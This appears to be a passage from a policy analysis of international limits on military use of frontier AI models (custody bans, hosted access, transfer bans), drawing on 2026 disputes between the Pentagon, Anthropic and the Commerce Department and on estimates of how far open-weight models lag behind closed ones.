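Harack and colleagues compare transfers of AI knowledge and resources with older nuclear energy deals. They find that both are limited by the recipient's ability to show that it will not use what it received against the sender's interests. They expect privacy-preserving checks to bring only a marginal improvement within a few years. They rate such transfers as verifiable today if the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable, which means the sender must still accept some uncertainty.

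Model weights are harder to safeguard than AI chips. A chip can be in only one place, so inspectors can return a year later and check that it's still there. Weights can be copied, so finding them where the recipient said they would be doesn't rule out a second copy elsewhere. Sealed devices that tie an encrypted model to one piece of hardware might solve this, but nobody has built them for this purpose.

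A state that wants to help an ally without giving up control can offer access to a model over a network instead of sharing its weights. It can withdraw that access later, which it could not do after sharing the weights.

### The Pentagon's dispute with a supplier

Two disputes in the United States in 2026 tested how much control a supplier and a government have over the use of a frontier model. The first was over contract terms the Pentagon had sought in autumn 2025, when it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

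On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

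Once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, or see what users asked. Monitoring software gave prompts risk scores that the company could not read. Its two restrictions were "purely contractual", and it had no technical way to enforce them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the court found that the company had no such power.

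The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the majority, answering the point that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", said that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A supplier may therefore have no control over the copy its customer is running but a lot over the next one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

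OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, describes a form of hosting that gives the supplier more control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says its models will run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. Staff with security clearances will help oversee the work, and OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

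OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because the models would have to be installed on the weapons. That claim is too strong, since a drone with a working radio link could send its video to a model in the cloud. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

Neither arrangement gives a foreign government much assurance. The logs go to the supplier or the Pentagon, which have no duty to share them with a rival. The restrictions also last only as long as the customer accepts them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who would never claim a veto, and the Pentagon later replaced the company.

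Even the president's public ban on Anthropic's models could have misled a rival about what American intelligence was using. In April, less than two months after Trump's order, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

### An export order that shut down two models

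A government can have great power over a model supplier. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, could access its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

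The letter treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had said in earlier opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A January 2025 rule restricted the export of model weights, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department soon lifted the controls altogether and that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

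The government closed two frontier models to the whole world with one letter and no inspectors. This was possible because customers could use the models only through a connection that one company could switch off. The letter would not have affected weights that people had already downloaded.

A rival could not rely on this power to restrain the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order when it took effect. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Washington can drop such a measure as quickly as it imposes it. The letter was also meant to restrict rivals. It placed no limit on American forces, and one of its legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence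 services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the technology.

### What an army could download anyway

An access limit can deny an army only the lead that frontier models have over the best open-weight ones. Estimates of that lead depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general ability and hacking, while *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates the lead in hacking alone. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

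| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall scores | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Forum analysis | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

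The secret tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar military work, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A reasonable range for the gap is therefore three to ten months. It could be wider if developers have much better models they haven't released, since outsiders can't test those.

Restricting access to a model can keep its capabilities scarce for only a few months. In June, the Commerce Department issued an export order restricting two models, including Claude Mythos 5. In November, within five months of the order, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone with enough hardware could then run. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks built to test hacking ability, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one.

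For routine military work, a gap of this size may matter less than the time it takes to certify a system, which can exceed a year at the Pentagon. An army that approved open-weight models in three months could field better AI than one that spent a year approving a frontier model. A few months' lead could matter much more in hacking, where the first side to find a flaw can use it before anyone fixes it.

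The small gap also gives armies less reason to cheat. Breaking an access limit gives an army only a newer model than the free ones, whereas breaking a narrowness limit gives it a general-purpose model it would otherwise lack. In the earlier deterrence example, cutting the gain from cheating from 100 to 10 lowered the detection probability needed from 0.71 to 0.20. An access limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it also achieves less because it denies armies only a small advantage.

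### Keeping weights from others, and restraint between rivals

The United States and China might both want to keep frontier weights from third countries and armed groups. The nuclear powers made a similar bargain in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred them from transferring nuclear weapons but let them keep their own. A rule like this requires the leading states to give up little, which makes it easier to negotiate.

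A transfer ban without China would leave other countries plenty of models to download. Scher and Thiergart observe that the United States could control frontier development through its own laws, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and very strong security for weights preserved the American lead. But by Raschka's count a Chinese open-weight model is only 93 days behind, so there is little lead to preserve.

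A joint ban would have to cover publication, which transfers the weights to everyone at once. The ban on publication is the only part of an access limit that is easy to verify, because anybody can see that a company has posted a file. A secret transfer to an ally would be much harder to detect. Even so, detecting publication comes too late to undo the harm because, as AISI points out, nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The joint ban would probably also restrict China more, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

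Even a perfect transfer ban would not restrain the two leading states, because each has its own frontier developers. A custody ban would in principle restrain them, but only if companies stayed separate from their governments. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, and Hegseth threatened to compel an American company to cooperate. Either government could obtain the weights within hours of deciding it needed them.

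A neutral host would be best for hosted access, if both sides could trust one. An army would not send war plans to a data centre that its rival controls, and if it ran the data centre itself, it would have custody of the weights. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about joint institutions in general, because these tend to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing shared resources. One of their examples is the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries that its members needed for war. Unlike the United States and China, however, those members wanted to integrate their economies.

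### Judging the three rules

| | Custody ban | Hosted access | Transfer ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | All military use of frontier models, but not of open-weight ones a few months behind | Use on weapons and closed networks, plus whatever the host refuses | Third parties only |
| **Observability** | Very poor for stored copies, better for models running in monitored data centres | Fair at the declared site, very poor elsewhere | Excellent for publication, poor for secret transfers |
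| **Secrets exposed** | Contents of military computers | Requests that may contain targets and plans | Few for the sender, more for a recipient that has to prove compliance |
| **Drift** | Fast, as open-weight models catch up | Fast, for the same reason | Fast, for the same reason |
| **Breakout time** | Minutes to load a hidden copy, perhaps hours to get one from a company | The same | Hours to send the weights, with no way to get them back |

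Hosted access is the best of the three for restraint between rivals, because it gives inspectors a definite place to watch and keeps frontier models off weapons. It still needs most of the monitoring equipment required for a limit on data-centre computing. It also permits much of what a narrowness limit forbids, since an army could use the hosted model for planning and targeting unless the agreement prohibited this. The transfer ban is worth considering for a different purpose, to slow the spread of dangerous models to states and groups that could not build their own.

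All three rules must also define "frontier model". A fixed list of names would be out of date within months. If the rule covers the most capable models at any given time, an army can lawfully adopt each model once newer ones have overtaken it, so the rule only imposes a delay. That delay could still be useful, because testers would have several months to find a model's faults before soldiers depended on it. But it would be incompatible with the Pentagon's aim of giving troops the latest models within 30 days of release.
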